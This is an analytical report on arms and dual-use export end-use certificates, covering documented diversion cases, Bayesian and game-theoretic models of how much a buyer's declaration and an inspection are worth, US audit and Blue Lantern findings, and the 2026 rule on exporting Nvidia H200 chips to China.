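Conflict Armament Research, a weapons-tracing organization, spent three years documenting arms recovered from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In December 2017 it reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought weapons and ammunition, mostly from EU members in eastern Europe, and supplied them to opposition forces in Syria. These retransfers broke the terms that the two governments had agreed with the exporters. A licensing officer in eastern Europe would have had little reason to doubt a certificate from the United States. Some of the weapons then reached Islamic State. One anti-tank missile went from an EU factory to the United States, then to a party in the Syrian war, and then to Islamic State in Iraq, all within about two months.

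Two months left little time for a change of plan, so the American buyers had probably earmarked the missile for Syria before it left the factory. If so, their promise not to pass it on was false when they made it. The official who signed may not have known this, because one office in a large government can give assurances to suppliers while another arms foreign fighters. The signature shows only what the first office was willing to state in writing. Probably neither office wanted Islamic State to get the missile, but no certificate could have prevented that once the weapon was in Syria.

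The Swiss manufacturer RUAG sold hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2003 and 2004, and GRIP says the UAE promised not to re-export them to countries at war. In 2004 the UAE offered some of them to Jordan to support its fight against terrorism. The grenades went from Jordan to Turkey and then to Syria, where they turned up in 2012 with the rebel Free Syrian Army in the town of Marea. A joint Swiss and Emirati investigation traced the route but did not clear up the details of the later transfers. The transfer to Jordan may have been a real change of plan, but it came so soon after the sale that the UAE could have had Jordan in mind when it made the promise.

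The UAE gave its grenades to a friendly government for a respectable purpose, and after two more handovers they ended up in Syria. This could happen without the UAE wanting a war there or even foreseeing one. Project Ploughshares points out that recipients of diverted weapons are in no way accountable to the original exporter. The exporter's control over the goods therefore weakens with each handover.

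*Post-shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020) and GRIP describe other weapons that left the possession of the government that had lawfully bought them.

| Weapons | Sold to | Later found with | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish AT-4 rocket launchers, 1980s | Venezuela | The FARC, a Colombian rebel group, 2008 | Unclear |
| Bulgarian machine guns and rockets, 2005–11 | Iraq | Islamic State | Islamic State seized most of them when it took Mosul in June 2014 |
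| Swiss ammunition, 2009 | Qatar | Libyan rebels, 2011 | Qatar blamed "an error in military logistics" |
| Belarusian Mi-24 attack helicopter, 2014 | UAE | The Libyan National Army, an armed group, April 2015 | The transfer had no permission from Belarus and broke a UN arms embargo |

The Iraqi case is the clearest example of a buyer signing honestly and still failing to keep its promise. Islamic State got the weapons because Iraq's army lost a city and failed to defend the depots, not because Iraq decided to arm the group. Better questions about Iraq's intentions in 2005 would not have helped, but questions about how well it could guard its stocks might have. The Swedish launchers surfaced with the FARC about two decades or more after the sale, which shows how long such a promise has to hold.

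These cases don't show how often trusted buyers pass weapons on. GRIP reports that Conflict Armament Research had documented more than 11,000 cases of diversion in 23 countries since 2011, but nobody keeps a comparable count of arms that were not diverted. Nor do the cases show that a certificate from an established government is worthless. But the buyer's reputation did not prevent these failures, and there are reasons to expect that it wouldn't.

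A government's good standing usually rests on its alliances, its record as a customer and its ability to pay. Those qualities can also give it a reason to pass weapons on, because a wealthy state with allies may want to arm them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined the war in Yemen in 2015. According to Project Ploughshares, they have since supplied weapons to Yemeni militias as well as to the government they were supporting. American media found that armored vehicles the United States had exported to the UAE had reached one militia, the Giants Brigade. The brigade faces credible allegations of serious violations of the laws of war and of using child soldiers. An exporter approving a sale before 2015 could not have taken the buyer's role in that war into account.

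Exporters are also reluctant to punish a good customer. When Swiss ammunition turned up in Libya, Switzerland froze arms exports to Qatar for six months and sent officials to Doha for an explanation. Qatar gave its answer about logistics, and trade resumed. Project Ploughshares adds that long contracts can include penalties for suspending deliveries, and that a government protecting a lucrative sale may say it has seen no credible evidence of diversion. A buyer that expects this response risks little by breaking its promise.

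A buyer's past conduct should be a better guide than its general standing, but only if exporters use it. The Swiss grenades case had been public for about two years when the UAE received the Belarusian helicopter, which was in Libya by April 2015. Project Ploughshares found that most countries supplying Saudi Arabia and the UAE appeared to have taken no steps against the risk of diversion to Yemen, even though UN experts had repeatedly linked the violence there to continuing arms supplies. Switzerland, by contrast, responded to its own cases by sending officials, starting in 2013, to check whether buyers still had the weapons.

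## How much a declaration should change the approver's mind

A licensing officer knows that some certificates are false, but not whether the one in a new application is. How far a signature should lower the officer's estimate of the risk depends on how often dishonest buyers sign compared with honest ones.

### What a signature adds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. If one buyer in a hundred plans to divert the goods, the odds that a given buyer is dishonest are 1 to 99. The rule is then:

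odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the buyer is dishonest, divided by the chance of seeing it if the buyer is honest. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the buyer is dishonest.

Suppose that 99% of honest buyers and 97% of dishonest ones sign when asked. (These figures are invented, but a buyer who refuses to sign usually gets no goods, so few diverters would refuse.) The ratio is 97/99, or 0.98, so a signature moves the odds that the buyer is dishonest only from 1:99 to about 1:101, and the officer learns almost nothing from it.

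Now add a check, such as asking whether the quantity ordered fits the buyer's factory. Suppose that 60% of dishonest buyers fail it and 5% of honest ones do. A failure multiplies the odds by 12, and a pass multiplies them by 0.42. For 10,000 buyers the numbers work out like this:

| Buyers | Dishonest | Honest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Refused to sign | 3 | 99 | 2.9% |
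| Signed | 97 | 9,801 | 0.98% |
| Signed, then failed the check | 58 | 490 | 10.6% |
| Signed, then passed the check | 39 | 9,311 | 0.4% |

A refusal to sign is stronger evidence than a signature, because it should roughly triple the approver's estimate of the risk. But hardly anyone refuses, and nearly all who do are honest.

Even among buyers who fail the check, about nine in ten are honest. An authority that refused them all would turn away 490 honest buyers to stop 58 dishonest ones. That may be justified for missile parts, but for pressure gauges a second inquiry is probably better. If the second check were as good as the first and independent of it, a buyer who failed both would have a 59% chance of being dishonest. Independence is hard to get, because a second inquiry may rely on the same source as the first. An officer who twice asked General Gueï's office about the ammunition for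 Côte d'Ivoire would have received the same false answer both times.

The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate. If 30% of buyers in a trade were dishonest, a signature would leave the risk at just under 30%, and a passed check would lower it only to about 15%.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that people can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can verify. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would hate it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she gives the same answer either way and the employer learns nothing.

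A buyer usually wants the licensing officer to believe that the end use is legitimate, whether or not it is. A factory that will use gauges to enrich uranium wants the officer to believe they are for making semiconductors, just as a factory that will actually make semiconductors does.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. When their interests partly agree, the sender can convey information, but only in broad categories, and the closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn. Different entries on one export form can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. A buyer will normally give the correct pressure range, because a gauge with the wrong range is useless to it. The officer can then ask whether a semiconductor plant needs that range.

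Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than the theory predicts. Less lying makes it more worthwhile to ask buyers about their plans, while less questioning may help explain why so few exporters telephoned Guinea.

A statement can carry more information if it is harder for a dishonest person to make than for an honest one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least one and a half units and 1 to everyone else, the more productive workers get the education, because they keep 1.25 after costs. The less productive workers would keep only 0.5, so they don't. The employer can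 then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer could not use it to distinguish them.

Most of what goes into a certificate, such as an official stamp, costs a dishonest buyer about as much as an honest one, so it should do little to change the approver's mind. Peter Jusko reportedly charged $50,000 for a false Guinean certificate, but that price would deter only buyers who stood to gain less than $50,000, and traffickers kept buying from him.

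A buyer's consent to inspection is better evidence than a bare statement of purpose. An honest factory would only have to spend a morning showing an official around, while a diverter would risk being caught. This difference shrinks as a visit becomes less likely. If the buyer expects no visit, a diverter can consent as easily as an honest factory, and the approver learns nothing from the promise.

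Spence also separates signals, which an applicant can change, from indices, which the applicant cannot. A buyer's trading record before the order is close to an index, and a front company set up last month has no such record. In the job market, an employer eventually sees how a new worker performs and corrects any mistaken belief about diplomas, but a licensing authority may never find out where the goods went, so it can go on overrating certificates for years.

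### When diversion pays

Inspection games are mathematical models of a party tempted to break a rule and an inspector who cannot look everywhere. According to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, the field grew out of arms control in the 1960s. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, set out a version in which an inspection can miss the violation. Rearranged slightly, their model implies that diversion pays when:

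gain > chance of inspection × chance that the inspection detects it × penalty

The penalty here means everything the buyer loses if caught, including the gain itself. The condition assumes that the buyer cares only about expected profit, and a frightened or law-abiding buyer would be easier to deter.

In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, the US inspected about one in 14,600 shipments to China and Hong Kong, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Suppose an inspection detects diversion 60% of the time. A buyer who diverts a shipment then has about a one in 24,000 chance of being caught. If the buyer stands to gain $1 million, it would take a potential loss of about $24 billion to deter them.

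No legal system imposes anything like that on one shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls dual-use exports, lists the American penalties in *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. The criminal fine is at most $1 million, though individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years. If the buyer lost only its $1 million gain and a $1 million fine, inspectors would have to visit 83% of shipments. If being caught cost it $20 million in total, perhaps because it could no longer buy American goods, they would have to visit only about one in 12.

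The $24 billion figure is a worst case because it treats every shipment as equally likely to get a visit. Officials aim visits at shipments that look risky, and the 14,600 includes ordinary trade that no weapons program would want. If every visit fell on the riskiest 1% of shipments, each of those would have a one in 146 chance of a visit, and the necessary loss would be about $243 million. For the riskiest 0.1%, the necessary loss would be about $24 million, which a large company could conceivably lose.

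A buyer who diverts ten shipments also takes the risk ten times, and one visit may uncover all of them. Customs officers, informers and intelligence agencies catch some diverters as well. BIS made a similar point when it disputed the audit's main finding, replying that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. (An end-use check is either a pre-license check, made before approval, or a post-shipment verification, made after delivery.)

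But how much targeting helps depends on how well officials do it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, found that one specialist looked for suspicious transactions from the past 12 months while another went back five years. None of the specialists had carried out a risk assessment. If a buyer's order doesn't match anyone's idea of a suspicious shipment, the chance of an inspection may be even lower than one in 14,600.

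Detection must also lead to a penalty, and a delayed penalty deters less than a prompt one. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus during that audit's period and had closed seven, partly because a case usually takes four to five years.

Raising penalties may not reduce violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that a harsher penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law and leaves the amount of crime the same. In their simplest game, a violator gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 on a wasted visit. In the only stable outcome, the inspector visits two times in three and the other party violates one time in four. If the violator's loss triples to 3, the inspector can cut back to two visits in five before cheating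 becomes tempting again, and the violation rate stays at one in four.

This happens because the inspector saves effort as soon as people behave. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) examines an inspector who instead commits to a random schedule in advance. The other party then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, but it can count the visits, so an inspector who uses them up early leaves it free to cheat. If the inspector has one visit for two months and the fine equals the gain from cheating, the best plan is to visit in the first month with probability one-third and otherwise visit in the second. An authority that visits each buyer once and never returns leaves the buyer free to cheat after that visit, which is the mistake this schedule is meant to avoid.

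### What failed checks say about other buyers

According to the Russia and Belarus audit, officials carried out 676 end-use checks connected with the two countries in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable (they saw signs of a breach) and 94 unverified (they could not complete the check). The unfavorable share, about 6%, should not be read as the share of buyers who were lying.

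Officials had picked these buyers because something about them looked risky, so their failure rate should be higher than that of buyers in general. Other errors lower the rate, because some diverters pass the check and unverified buyers aren't counted as failures, though some of them are probably worse than the unfavorable ones. One company did not answer requests for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. Counting unverified results as failures raises the rate to about 20%.

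The share of unfavorable checks also depends on whom officials choose to visit. It rose from about 1% in the first year (2 of 174) to about 7% in the second (36 of 502). Diversion may have increased as Russia looked for ways around the new controls, and officials may also have become better at targeting their checks. The totals are not enough to tell how much each contributed. The same caution applies to figures from Blue Lantern, the State Department's program of checks on arms exports.

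Suppose officials visit 200 of the 10,000 invented buyers in the Bayes example, and choose well enough that 30 of the 200 are dishonest. About 13% of the 200 will fail the check, although only 1% of all the buyers are dishonest. If officials chose the 200 at random instead, about 5.5% would fail, and nearly all of those would be honest.

Officials can correct for the check's errors if they select buyers at random. If they know that the check fails 5% of honest buyers and 60% of dishonest ones, they can subtract 5 percentage points from the observed failure rate and divide by 0.55 to recover the true share of dishonest buyers, 1%. With targeted checks, the same calculation would give the share only among the buyers they chose to check.

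BIS approved 642 visits for China and Hong Kong in five years. Even if all of them had been random, a check this crude would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, too wide to distinguish 1% from 4%. BIS would also have had to give up every targeted visit during that time, which no enforcement agency would or should accept.

Choosing a small share of visits at random would still be useful. If buyers picked for their warning signs failed no more often than buyers picked at random, officials would know that the signs did not predict failure. Random visits could also reveal kinds of diversion that officials had not thought to look for, and no buyer could be sure of avoiding a visit by looking ordinary. The auditors wrote that BIS currently has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

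### What an unchecked declaration is still good for

A signature is weak evidence, but an authority still has reason to collect a declaration it has no time to check. The best reason is that the declaration is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

A declaration commits the buyer to an account before the buyer knows what investigators will find. Investigators can then compare that account with flight plans, invoices or the goods themselves. Sometimes the order itself conflicts with the declaration, which is stronger grounds for suspicion than an unusual order alone. For example, BIS warns exporters about customers who say they will not make advanced chips but order equipment used mainly for making them.

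An ordinary promise about the future can be honest when made and become misleading when plans change. American rules also address this problem. They treat each statement as "continuing in effect", and anyone who has made one must report a material change of fact or intention. A buyer who was honest in January and changes its plans in June therefore breaks the law by staying silent.

This benefit disappears if the wording fits more than one account of events. India could say "peaceful purposes" before and after its explosion without contradicting itself. The benefit also disappears if investigators cannot establish who presented the paper, as with the Swiss broker who said someone else had used his documents.

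The declaration also affects who is responsible. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, an exporter can rely on what a customer says, and repeat it in official documents, unless there are warning signs. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a buyer who turns down routine installation. Once such a sign appears, the exporter must inquire. If it ships the goods without getting an explanation, it risks being treated as having known about any violation. Telling the sales staff not to discuss end use is no defense and usually makes the exporter's position worse.

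This is fair to an honest exporter, who cannot follow every gauge to its destination. But if the exporter had no warning and the buyer is a shell company abroad, the declaration moves the blame to a company that the state can't punish as it could the exporter, and nobody may be held responsible. The arrangement works only while exporters have something to lose by ignoring warning signs.

A false declaration can also be an offense in itself. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged three senior officers of the Aperia Group with conspiring to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of servers it was buying. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) says that the statements date from November 2023 to February 2025 and that four companies face fraud charges too. The charges have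 not led to convictions. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) gives a maximum sentence of 20 years. In it, the minister describes the investigation as independent of any breach of US controls on Nvidia chips. The charges concern what the accused told their suppliers, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone broke US export law.

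In the United States, BIS rules forbid making false statements to the government "indirectly through any other person", which covers a buyer who lies to an exporter so that the exporter will pass the lie on to the licensing office. For arms, the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Misrepresentation and omission of facts* makes it unlawful to use an export document containing a false statement. FindLaw's *Misrepresentation and omission of facts* lists among these documents the "nontransfer and use certificate", the form on which a foreign buyer of American arms makes its promises.

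The possibility of punishment makes a declaration more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to statements that people can withhold but cannot falsify. How far a certificate is from cheap talk depends on the punishment the signer expects for lying, and therefore on the chance of detection. The threat of 20 years in prison adds very little to a certificate's credibility if nobody ever checks whether it is true.

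The threat of prosecution adds nothing to a declaration when no court can reach the signer. No exporting country was likely to prosecute President Mobutu, for example, for the certificates he gave to UNITA. BIS can still punish a foreign company by denying it American exports. That matters to a manufacturer that will need spare parts for the next decade, but not to a front company that plans to close after one shipment.

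## Checks made before approval

A licensing officer learns very little from a signature, but can still check the certificate before approving the sale. The usual checks range from reading the form, which takes minutes, to visiting the buyer, which can take months. The quicker checks mostly test the document, and none of the usual checks can establish that a buyer will keep to its stated purpose.

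| Check, cheapest first | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Reading every field | None of the four questions by itself, though it can expose contradictions |
| Secure paper | Whether the blank form is genuine, but not who filled it in |
| Asking the issuing ministry | Whether the certificate is genuine and the signer had authority |
| Watch list | No question directly, but a bad record is evidence about what the buyer is doing and will do |
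| Visit to the buyer | Whether the stated purpose is plausible now |

### Reading the form

A forger can fill in every field as well as a ministry can, so a complete form proves nothing about where it came from. The form is still useful if the officer compares its entries with the rest of the application.

American officials often skipped this comparison. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses commercial arms exports, has a written list of what each application must contain. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Export Licensing* (2019) found that 20 of the 21 approved applications it examined lacked something on the list. In eight, the goods, quantities or values on the end-use certificate did not match the application and the purchase order, with no explanation on file.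 Managers replied that some of the requirements were out of date. That is a fair answer for some of the gaps, but not for mismatched quantities. The directorate's licensing office had also lost 28% of its staff and no longer had a working training division. The directorate had carried out all the audit's recommendations by March 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2023).

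In one of the 21 applications, an American gunmaker asked to sell 400,000 rifles, two million magazines and 586 million rounds of ammunition to the Philippine customs bureau for "military use". Officials had returned its first two applications because of errors. It applied again on 25 July 2017, and the next day a licensing officer found that the application met all the requirements. Two other State Department offices approved the sale because no policy barred sending such goods to the customs bureau. On 23 August, an officer with authority to approve deals of up to $50 million issued the license, although the sale was worth more than $1 billion.

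In October the gunmaker could not reach its middleman and asked the US embassy in Manila for help. Officials then learned that the middleman and a Florida company in the deal had "disappeared" and a Philippine customs officer involved had lost their job. The directorate revoked the license on 7 November.

The two rejections had helped the gunmaker improve its application, but they did not make the deal more believable. Even in the third version, the purchase order did not state an end use. A customs representative had signed for both the recipient and the end user, but nobody had signed for the Philippine government. That signature would at least have involved someone outside the bureau. In the inspector general's account, nobody asked the most useful question, which was why a customs bureau needed 400,000 rifles.

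### Sweden's paper and its embassy route

Secure paper makes a blank certificate hard to copy. The OSCE's handbook on small arms recommends printing certificates on banknote paper, and Sweden does this with its own form. Because the Swedish authorities supply the blanks, they avoid a problem that officials in Bulgaria and Romania failed to solve, which was knowing what a genuine letter from Togo or Burkina Faso looks like.

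Genuine paper shows only that the blank form came from Sweden. An exporter or broker with a real blank could still forge the buyer's signature. The way the form is returned addresses this problem. According to Bromley and Griffiths, the exporter has the customer complete the form, and a signed copy then goes to the licensing authority through the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country. In the British procedure, the exporter submits the declaration directly to the authority.

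The embassy route makes it harder for a broker to invent a customer or alter a form after the customer has signed it. Embassy staff are also in the same country as the supposed signer and can find out who works at the ministry more easily than an official in Stockholm can. If they collect the form from the ministry, they have good evidence of its origin and some evidence of the signer's authority, but if they forward whatever a courier brings them, they have little evidence of either.

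The route a certificate takes cannot show that its stated purpose is true. President Mobutu could have signed a Swedish form and had his staff take it to the embassy. The Mexican officials who left certain states off their certificates could have done the same, and their lists would still have been false if printed on banknote paper.

For small arms, Sweden has required a certificate on the buyer's own letterhead in addition to this form. The buyer gives that certificate to the exporter. The current forms page of the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, the Swedish licensing authority, lists one declaration that exporters must order from the authority. For the other certificates, it provides text for buyers to copy onto their own stationery and sign by hand. That stationery is easier to imitate than banknote paper, so the authority has more reason to confirm those certificates with their supposed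 issuers.

In 2008, when UN members discussed a standard end-use certificate, the United States objected that illicit brokers could forge one. It argued for inspections before and after shipment, including random ones. The objection is strong against relying on paper alone, but weaker against a form returned through an embassy, because the forger would also have to deceive the embassy.

### Asking the issuing ministry

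To authenticate a certificate, an official sends a copy to the ministry named on it and asks whether the ministry issued it for these goods and this exporter, and whether the signer had the authority to sign it. The official should find the ministry's contact details independently, because those printed on a forged certificate may belong to the forger.

Officials also need genuine sample certificates and the names of people to ask. By September 2009, 47 of the OSCE's 56 members had exchanged samples. That exchange would not have helped with the certificates forged in the names of Guinea, Togo and Zambia, which are not OSCE members. Bromley and Griffiths recommended similar exchanges in Africa, Asia and the Americas.

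This check has a better record of stopping bad deals than reading the form or using secure paper. For example, it helped stop sales based on the forged Zambian certificates. It takes little staff time, but an honest buyer may have to wait a long time for its own government to reply. The State Department Office of Inspector General found that two American inquiries in one country took 151 and 206 days because the host government was slow to respond. In another country, the government typically took two months to answer.

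This check is worthless if an authority treats silence as a yes, since a forger can pick a government that seldom replies. American agencies have had this problem with each other. Under Commerce Department rules, an agency reviewing an export application is assumed to have no objection unless it objects properly within 30 days. *Export Controls*, a 2025 GAO report on firearms exports, found that one State Department bureau would have opposed a couple of sales but missed the deadline, and Commerce approved them.

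Sometimes asking the buyer's government is the only practical check. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, the State Department suspended its routine checks in Ukraine and verified transactions with the Ukrainian embassy in Washington, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The embassy could confirm that Ukraine had ordered the weapons, but American officials had to take its word for how Ukraine would use them.

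### Watch lists

A watch list is a database of names that officials compare with the parties to each application. The State Department's list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarizes the department's annual reports. Officials reviewed 173,514 name matches that year and started just over 390 checks abroad, or roughly one for every 440 matches. Many matches presumably involved different people or companies with similar names.

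Watch lists can catch a buyer or broker whose paperwork is good. The Tanzanian certificate that Bromley and Griffiths reproduced was fairly complete, but public reports had already linked a company named on it to arms transfers to African war zones. An officer could have found that link by searching for the company's name, but not by reading the certificate alone.

A trafficker can get around the list by setting up a new company. In addition, some of the officials who needed the American lists could not use them. The State and Commerce Departments agreed in 2019 to share their lists, but GAO found that the agreement expired in November 2022 and that officials took about two weeks to notice. They kept exchanging data informally but had not signed a new agreement by January 2025. The State Department bureau that coordinates the department's reviews of Commerce firearms applications had no access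 to the department's own list, and the office that keeps the list said the bureau had never asked for it.

In Guatemala, where more than half the population lived in poverty in 2023, that bureau identified 43 resellers or distributors of expensive firearms. Any one of them might have looked ordinary, but together they suggested that more guns were arriving than the local market could plausibly absorb, which a list of names could not have revealed. The bureau's officials said findings like this contributed to changes in Commerce's licensing policy in May 2024.

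### How Blue Lantern works

Visits are the most expensive check before approval. The State Department created the Blue Lantern program in 1990 to check the arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. GAO describes how a check proceeds:

1. **Selection.** Analysts choose a deal because of warning signs, a referral from another official or a match on the watch list. In fiscal 2021 they started 281 checks, against 19,125 authorizations and requests, which is between 1% and 2%.
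2. **Request.** The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls sends a cable to the US embassy in the buyer's country, often with specific questions. It wants an answer within 30 days for a pre-license check and 45 days for a post-shipment verification.
3. **Inquiry.** Embassy staff write to the host government or to another party. The directorate recommends a visit, particularly to an unfamiliar company, because staff can then look at how it operates, stores weapons and keeps its inventory.
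4. **Result.** The embassy cables its findings back, and the directorate closes the case as favorable or unfavorable. If practical difficulties prevented the check, it can close the case as "no action".
5. **Consequence.** After an unfavorable pre-license check, the directorate can refuse the license, return the application or add conditions. It also updates the watch list and may refer the case to investigators.

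A pre-license check can also establish whether the named end user ordered the goods. This is the best defense against a trafficker who uses a real company's name without its knowledge, because the company can say that it never placed the order.

After approval, program officials can still make a pre-shipment check if new information raises doubts, though they rarely do. After delivery, they can check whether the right parties received the goods and are using them as the license requires. The department may suspend or revoke the license if either check is unfavorable. In 2019 the department also began reviewing foreign defense companies that had come under new foreign ownership, and it had done about 50 reviews by the time of GAO's report.

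Pre-license checks have exposed false buyers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, describes a 2004 application to send pistols to Central America. Officials learned only by making inquiries outside the paperwork that the named end user was a front company, set up by a gun dealer already under investigation for breaking local firearms laws. The State Department refused the license.

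The usefulness of a visit depends on who makes it. The inspector general's auditors watched one embassy officer visit a firearms dealer. She did not tell the dealer that American rules prohibited unauthorized resale or that officials might return, and she did not know she was supposed to. At both posts the auditors visited, the officers were given the job as an extra duty after they arrived, and neither had any training for it.

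### What "unfavorable" has meant

National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020 End Use Monitoring Defense Articles and Defense Services* defines an unfavorable result as a finding that officials could not verify or that conflicted with the license application. Such a result does not mean that officials caught a buyer diverting goods, since a buyer that ignores the embassy's letters can get the same result as one that illegally resells missiles. Other causes include poor storage, damaging information about a party, and a participant not named on the license.

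The figures below come from the law firm's summaries of the State Department's annual reports. A check can be unfavorable for more than one reason.

| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Refusal to cooperate | Unauthorized retransfer or re-export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 585 | 29% | 68 | 3 |
| 2019 | 181 | Unclear | 4 | 5 |
| 2020 | 181 | 24% | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 256 | 30% | 29 | 4 |
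| 2022 | 226 | 30% | 25 | 3 |
| 2024 | 341 | 36% | 32 | 4 |
| 2025 | Over 350 | 27% | 55 | – |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems* gives the 2019 share as both "more than 40 percent" and 55.8%, so the correct figure is unclear. The department also changed its counting method that year, so the 2018 figures are not directly comparable with the later ones. It had previously counted every application that a finding might indirectly affect, and it said the new method avoided "false assurances of favorable results".

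In 2022, 67 of the 226 closed cases were unfavorable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* reports that none of them documented potential or actual diversion, but three involved unauthorized re-exports or retransfers. Most people would say that passing weapons to an unapproved user is diversion, so the State Department evidently uses the word more narrowly. Even if all three count as diversion, they make up only about 1% of the closed cases, compared with the 30% that were unfavorable.

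The 1% is a poor estimate of how often buyers pass weapons on, because some of the 226 were pre-license checks, which cannot find a retransfer when the goods have not left. A retransfer rate would have to use post-shipment checks alone, and the summaries do not separate them. Officials also chose the cases for their warning signs, so neither percentage applies to buyers in general.

In 2024, 123 of 341 cases were unfavorable, the highest clear share in the table, and refusal to cooperate was the leading cause. The overall unfavorable share fell in 2025, but refusals rose from 32 to 55 and probably contributed to more than half of the unfavorable results. A refusal is a warning sign, but an honest company may object to showing foreign officials its stock, or its government may tell it not to. A refusal therefore justifies delaying the license but does not prove a plan to divert.

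Regional results vary too much to say which regions are riskier. The share of unfavorable checks in sub-Saharan Africa was 40% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put the region at 1% of the 292 checks begun in 2024, or about three, so one or two cases can change the percentage a lot.

### Stopped deals and delayed buyers

The best measure of what Blue Lantern prevented is the number of applications it affected. In 2019 its findings led officials to recommend refusing an application, returning it or removing a party from it in more than 130 cases, compared with 57 in 2018. That is an upper limit on the deals stopped, because an exporter can correct a returned application or replace a removed party. For example, officials returned the application for the Philippine rifle license twice before approving it.

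Few checks led to investigations. Of 4,361 checks in fiscal years 2013 to 2021, officials referred 85, or about 2%, to the State Department's compliance office. In the same period, the office received 8,547 voluntary disclosures from exporters and others, which made up 94% of the cases it opened. The checks were more useful than this comparison suggests. Voluntary disclosures come from people willing to report their own mistakes, such as shipping an item their license did not cover, and a trafficker is unlikely to send one. A pre-license check that prevents an illegal sale may also leave no violation to refer.

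Calls to ministries and pre-license inquiries both stopped identifiable bad deals. Requirements for complete forms and banknote paper have no comparable successes, though they may have deterred some forgers without anyone recording it. They are useful mainly because they give officials specific claims to check by other means. Watch lists fall in between, because they help officials choose whom to investigate but are seldom enough to decide a case.

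For honest buyers, the main burden of these checks was delay. Six of the applications in the inspector general's sample needed a pre-license check, and all six passed. Three checks took no more than 30 days, one took 33 days, one took five months, and one took nearly seven. At one embassy, a departing officer failed to hand over the work, and two checks became overdue, one by more than 300 days and the other by more than 600. The more overdue check remained unfinished because the officer who knew the right people in the host government had left. Better handovers would have reduced these delays without making the checks less strict.

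### The rule on Nvidia H200 chips

In January 2026 the US government combined several of these checks in one rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China and Macau of the Nvidia H200, a chip for training and running AI models, and of chips with similar or lower performance. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such exports. It now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

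The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or divert manufacturing capacity from them. The total processing performance of the chips it sends to China and Macau can be at most half the total for the same product it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. It can prove some of this from its own sales records, but it has to rely on the buyer for much of what it says about end use.

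Customer screening is meant to deal with remote access. A company that owns the chips can rent out their computing power over the internet, so the real user may never see them. The exporter must therefore obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and give BIS a list of intended remote users with links to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. It must also verify, through the buyer if necessary, that nobody will transfer the weights of AI models trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.)

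The laboratory test is more independent. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample from each batch, but it must choose the sample itself. Before the chips leave, it has to certify that their processing performance, memory and connection speeds are no higher than those listed in the application.

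Laboratory testing is a good way to stop an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip on an H200 license, but it doesn't check the buyer's purpose. An H200 that will train a weather model would get the same test result as one that will help design a missile. The laboratory cannot answer any of the four questions behind an end-use declaration, and it finishes its work before the buyer has used the chip.

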